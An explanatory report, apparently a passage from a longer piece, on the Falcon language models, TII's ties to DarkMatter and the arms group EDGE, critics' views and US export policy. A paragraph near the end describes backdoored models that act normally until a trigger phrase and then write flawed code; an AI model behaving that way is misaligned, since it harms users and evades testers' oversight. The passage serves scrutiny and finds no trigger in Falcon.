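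ATRC probably owns at least part of SIRBAI, through VentureOne or TII. VentureOne was already commercialising TII's swarm software, and it would be odd for TII's chief executive to sign for a company in which TII or its parent had no stake. TII's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) also presents SIRBAI as a spin-out of TII's technology, but does not name its shareholders. A company register or a list of investors would show whether ATRC has a stake.

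That June 2026 announcement also shows that TII had become quite open about its defence work. SIRBAI and two other start-ups with TII technology were exhibiting at Eurosatory, a defence fair in Paris, in support of what TII called EDGE's "wider defence and security ecosystem". One of the others, CENTAURE.AI, connects existing cameras and surveillance equipment to an AI system that detects threats. TII stressed that in all three products "the human decides". But it also said that CENTAURE.AI could recommend or execute responses, so a buyer would need to know which actions the system can take before a person approves them.

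### Falcon in an intelligence system

Falcon has a documented defence use. In February 2025 EDGE's space company, FADA, launched TACTICA, a system that combines satellite images, intercepted signals, sensor readings and public information. Kasmi, then at EDGE, said that TACTICA used Falcon as its "AI orchestrator" and that TII had made the integration possible, according to EDGE Group's *EDGE Launches Next-Gen AI-Powered Geospatial Intelligence Platform at IDEX 2025* (2025). An orchestrator is usually the part of an AI system that interprets a request and selects the tools and data to use.

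According to EDGE Group's product page, *TACTICA AI*, an operator marks out an area of interest by voice, with Falcon handling the conversation, and the system brings up recent satellite images, live video and analysis of sensor data. TACTICA also classifies objects and infers connections between "targets", though the page does not make clear how much of this Falcon does. EDGE markets the system to schools and civilian bodies as well as armed forces. But in another announcement for the same exhibition, EDGE called it a C4I system, a military term for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.

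EDGE credited TII with making the integration possible, which points to active help, although anyone can download Falcon and an arms company could use it without TII's knowledge. EDGE has not said publicly which version of Falcon it used or whether it retrained the model. It has not named a customer either, so its material shows that Falcon is part of a military product, but not that any armed force has used that product in an operation.

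A start-up called TACTICA AI came closer to claiming such use in May 2026. Its platform was "already active in operational environments", according to *TACTICA AI Introduces Region’s First AI Platform for Mission-Critical, Real-Time Operational Decisions* (2026), a company press release published by City AM. TII had developed the underlying technology in less than 35 days, and defence and national security were listed first among the intended sectors. Kasmi spoke for the company, and the press contact had a TII email address.

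The start-up's product has the same name as EDGE's system and does much the same job, so the two are probably related. The press release does not explain how, or mention Falcon. It describes a mix of "proprietary" models from TII's research and models from other suppliers. The start-up may have kept Falcon, adapted it or replaced it, so its claim of operational use is not evidence that Falcon has been used in the field.

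## How have critics used these ties in judging Falcon, and what has been said in reply?

Critics have rarely used Al Bannai's ties to DarkMatter and EDGE against Falcon. They mostly criticise the UAE government, arguing that AI serves its security policy, that the government has unusual access to personal data, and that its companies might pass American technology to China. Much of this criticism concerns G42, which doesn't make Falcon. Al Bannai and TII have defended Falcon by pointing to its open release. Neither seems to have said publicly why users should trust a laboratory overseen by DarkMatter's founder.

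### Is the openness marketing?

In *Beyond Techwashing*, a chapter in a March 2024 collection from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, Al Khatib argued that the UAE's AI policy works as a "security regime". The government sets the policy from the top and uses companies to act for it abroad. The national security adviser chairs G42, the most prominent of these companies, and one of G42's subsidiaries works with the interior ministry on civil defence. Workers and journalists can do little to contest this, because the law restricts unions and free speech. On this view, the free release of Falcon and of Jais, the Arabic model, makes a closed system look attractive.

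The chapter makes a reasonable case about G42 but a poor one about Falcon. It links Falcon to the security adviser by wrongly crediting the model to G42, even though Al Khatib notes elsewhere that TII waived the royalties on it. Falcon does have ties to the security sector, since Al Bannai, the head of TII's parent council, also chairs the state arms group EDGE. But Al Khatib mentions EDGE only for its talks with foreign defence companies, and doesn't mention Al Bannai or DarkMatter.

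Al Khatib's objection to the word "open" is better supported. TII released Falcon 180B, a much larger model than the first, under its own version of Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. TII's version barred companies from selling access to the model as a hosted service without separate permission. Al Khatib attributes this restriction to Apache 2.0 itself, which has no such rule. By the usual definition, software with that restriction isn't open source. The restriction mainly affected cloud companies, though, and had little effect on people who ran the model on their own machines.

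Al Bannai has more or less conceded that the release was partly marketing. In TIME's *The UAE Is on a Mission to Become an AI Power*, Perrigo (2024) recounted his reasoning that if the model was as good as its 25-person team believed, the boost to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed. Before Falcon, Al Bannai said, "we were not on the map." Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face told Perrigo that the UAE's practice of releasing models and publishing research about them "benefits all". Both can be right, because a government's wish to improve its image doesn't make the model it releases less useful.

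### A "neutral" alternative

Al Bannai's main argument for Falcon is that countries need an alternative to the "proprietary AI from the large players", as he told Booth in TIME's September 2024 profile of him. By then Serbia, Uzbekistan and the Brazilian state of São Paulo had signed agreements to use the models. His is a good argument against depending on a few American companies, because a government can keep using a downloaded model even if it falls out with the developer.

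TII has also promoted Falcon as a choice for countries that don't want to side with either the United States or China. It republished a Rest of World article, *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, in which the reporter described the UAE as a "neutral tech power". Hakim Hacid, TII's chief researcher, called Falcon "a trusted and transparent alternative".

The UAE's neutrality between the US and China is debatable. In Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* in 2023, its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said he wanted the country to be the leading technology supplier to the Global South, in competition with China. TII trained the early Falcon models on Amazon's cloud. But even if the UAE were neutral, TII would not be independent of Abu Dhabi, about which DarkMatter's record raises doubts.

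Hacid also said that TII kept the right to change Falcon's terms or add "governance measures" if safety problems arose, and that it was building tools to observe how people use Falcon and so prevent misuse. Many AI companies monitor their services for the same reason. The tools matter mostly to people who use Falcon through an online service. Given who oversees the institute, those users could fairly ask what the tools record and who can see that data.

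### Does authoritarian rule help to build AI?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang made a different criticism in Project Syndicate in September 2024. Analysts usually credit the UAE's success in AI to money, cheap electricity and state support. Zhang argued that authoritarian government also helps, in two ways. A state that watches its population buys surveillance technology, so AI companies have a ready customer. It can also give those companies personal data that Western firms would struggle to obtain. She concluded that a democracy could not copy the UAE's approach.

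Most of her evidence came from other countries. She cited research by David Yang and co-authors, which found that Chinese AI companies with government contracts tended to be more innovative and commercially successful. She also cited a survey that ranked China and Saudi Arabia highest for public enthusiasm about AI. Her main example from the UAE was that the authorities had let firms train models on anonymised health records and on data from state-backed industries.

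Al Bannai has boasted of something very similar. He told Booth that the UAE had an advantage because it was willing to train models on private data, including hospital records. "We can all scrape data from public sources," he said. "The real jewel is in the private data." His statement strongly supports Zhang's claim about access because he is the official in charge of the programme.

But he was talking about future proprietary models for government and business clients, not the Falcon models that anyone can download. If anything, the remark suggests that Falcon's success had not depended on private data. Zhang opened her article with Falcon, but her argument applies better to the specialised products that Abu Dhabi builds on it. Booth reported that a version of Falcon was already being introduced in the UAE's health system.

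Zhang also wrote that the UAE enforces its privacy laws laxly because AI development takes priority. But Mukherjee and Alase, lawyers who practise there, called the health sector one of the most tightly regulated in the region in *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?* (2026). Abu Dhabi's health regulator is itself collecting data, connecting about 100 operating rooms to a system that captures video and audio alongside patient data, according to Semafor's *Operating rooms get AI equipped in the UAE*. Both accounts can be true, because strict rules can keep private companies away from medical records while the state decides which projects may use them. A state laboratory would then be well placed to get access. None of this shows that TII has misused anyone's records.

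### How often do critics mention DarkMatter or EDGE?

Very little of the commentary on Falcon mentions either company. Al Khatib, a critic, mentions EDGE only briefly, and the writers who say more are friendly. Two months after TII announced Falcon, Carchidi and Soliman (2023) discussed it alongside EDGE in *The technical is geopolitical*, an essay for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. They wrote that Abu Dhabi's AI strategy "dovetails with its plans to build up its defense industry", citing EDGE's purchase of a majority stake in the robot maker Milrem and the 11 new unmanned and autonomous systems EDGE had just unveiled.

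They saw this as a reason for the United States to cooperate more closely with the UAE. Their one reservation was that the UAE had not signed a February 2023 international call for responsible military use of AI, and they urged it to commit to such principles. They did not mention that the same man led ATRC and chaired EDGE, or that he had founded DarkMatter.

Thomas did cover DarkMatter, EDGE and Falcon in one article, but as three successes in Al Bannai's career. Booth's profile of him for TIME mentions neither DarkMatter nor EDGE, and moves straight from his early phone business to his views on AI. This is a serious omission in a portrait of one of the most influential people in AI, because readers would not learn that he chaired an arms manufacturer at the time. Perrigo's report introduces him only as ATRC's secretary general. Zhang, Axios and Rest of World name neither DarkMatter nor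 EDGE.

Readers therefore mostly have to put together the case against Falcon based on Al Bannai's record themselves. TII has faced little pressure to answer that case as a result, but the critics' silence doesn't make it weak, since the facts about his posts are public and well documented.

### Why Washington looked at G42 instead

American officials examined Abu Dhabi's AI sector closely in 2024, but their concern was that American technology could reach China through it. On 3 January Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. He also asked it to consider putting G42 and 13 related companies on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. He mainly feared that hardware and software from Microsoft, Dell and others would reach Chinese companies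 through G42, which he said had active relationships with Huawei and the genetics firm BGI.

In his letter, Gallagher called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42 that developed spyware, and wrote that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, had held leadership positions at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary. Five of the 13 companies on his list were Chinese firms with "DarkMatter" in their names. But he did not mention Al Bannai, TII, ATRC, EDGE or Falcon.

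Gallagher's account of DarkMatter needs some caution. Xiao's past job is a personal link and doesn't show that G42 owned any of DarkMatter, which had told Mozilla in 2019 that Al Bannai was its sole beneficial shareholder. Gallagher also presented no evidence beyond a shared name that the five Chinese firms belonged to the Emirati company. The committee's published summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), left out DarkMatter and covered only China and export controls.

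G42 rejected the allegations as "unfounded and irresponsible" (Cabral, 2024, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*). It acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities, which it called standard practice among global technology companies, and said that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with its American partners. A month later, Gallagher welcomed news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies (Export Compliance Daily, 2024, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*). The sale suggests that G42 took the threat of restrictions seriously, though it doesn't prove his allegations.

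TII was a less obvious target for this kind of inquiry because export controls are meant to stop restricted goods from reaching the wrong buyer. G42 was buying American hardware on a large scale and had Chinese partners, whereas TII had rented computing from Amazon for its best-known models and then published them for anyone, including Chinese companies, to download. The lack of attention to TII is therefore weak evidence about whether it would have passed an inquiry into surveillance or arms.

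US policy towards the UAE then became much friendlier. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is to fund and build a one-gigawatt part of it with OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI*. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of countries that qualify for more exemptions from export licences. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips. The UAE government and other approved companies also have licence-free access. TII's access would depend on whether the rule treats an Abu Dhabi government laboratory as part of the UAE government.

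In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests, including the strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The department did not present the change as a verdict on how the UAE uses AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the rule on other grounds, citing possible national security risks, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The rule promised favourable review for MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund that had used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment.

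Human rights have featured less in the American debate. Langlois's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall by the Wayside* objected after the 2025 visit that enthusiasm for AI ignored people living under "modern police states in the Gulf". That objection is closer to the concerns about DarkMatter than anything in the dispute over chips is.

### Has anyone answered for DarkMatter?

DarkMatter has denied the hacking allegations in court, but its denials concern its own conduct, not TII or Falcon. Al Bannai is not quoted on Project Raven in his interviews about Falcon with Booth and Thomas, and Hacid's remarks to Rest of World don't address it either. Neither Al Bannai nor TII is known to have directly addressed in public what DarkMatter's record means for Falcon. They may not have refused to, because the published interviews don't show anyone asking.

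Al Bannai's official biographies are a small clue to how the state regards the connection. In December 2022 the Abu Dhabi Space Debate, a government-backed conference, introduced him as the founder of DarkMatter, "which he expanded into a US$400 million business". EDGE used the same words in its January 2024 biography. By November 2024 EDGE had removed that sentence but kept the one about Axiom Telecom almost unchanged. In July 2025 its biography still did not mention DarkMatter.

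EDGE presented DarkMatter as an achievement for years after the 2019 Reuters report, and then stopped. The cut was probably deliberate, since the surrounding text barely changed. Either of two events in between could have made the company awkward to advertise. Gallagher's letter, which became public on 9 January 2024, described DarkMatter as a maker of spyware, and in April Al Bannai became an adviser to the president with the rank of minister. But Thomas's profile, based on an interview with Al Bannai, still celebrated DarkMatter that October, so he doesn't seem to have disowned it.

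### What can outsiders check for themselves?

Because Falcon's weights are public, critics can test the model themselves instead of relying on TII's account of how it behaves. A researcher can download it and ask it the same questions thousands of times, in Arabic and in English. The questions could cover the imprisonment of Ahmed Mansoor, the war in Yemen or the UAE's ban on political parties. The researcher could then ask matching questions about other governments and compare Falcon's answers with those of other models. The results would show whether Falcon criticises other governments freely but becomes vague about the UAE's, and others could repeat the test on the same version.

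None of the critics discussed here reports having done this, so their work contains no figures on whether Falcon favours the UAE government. TII's published scores don't measure that either. A model could get full marks on the Alyah dialect test, for example, and still refuse to discuss political prisoners.

If Falcon gave a biased answer, TII's staff might have trained it to avoid a subject, or it might have picked up a slant from its training text without anyone intending it. Al Khatib raised the second possibility about Jais, which was trained partly on social media, because the UAE has reportedly used automated accounts to spread its views on Sudan and Yemen. The same could happen to any model trained on Arabic web pages. To tell which cause was responsible, a researcher would need the full training data and the instructions that TII gave to the people who rated the model's answers.

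Hidden behaviour is harder still to rule out. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, and then to do something harmful, such as write code with a security flaw. Ordinary testing would miss this unless the tester happened to use the phrase. Nobody discussed here has produced evidence of such a trigger in Falcon, and the risk applies to every model whose training outsiders can't inspect. DarkMatter's history is a reason to examine Falcon more closely, but it isn't evidence of hidden behaviour.

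The weights also contain no record of who uses them, so a security agency could run Falcon on its own computers without leaving a trace in the public copy. Outsiders know that EDGE put Falcon into an intelligence system because EDGE advertised it. Leaks are unlikely to reveal secret uses. Al Khatib points out that UAE law forbids anyone to pass government information to an organisation without a licence, so an employee who disclosed such a use could face prosecution.
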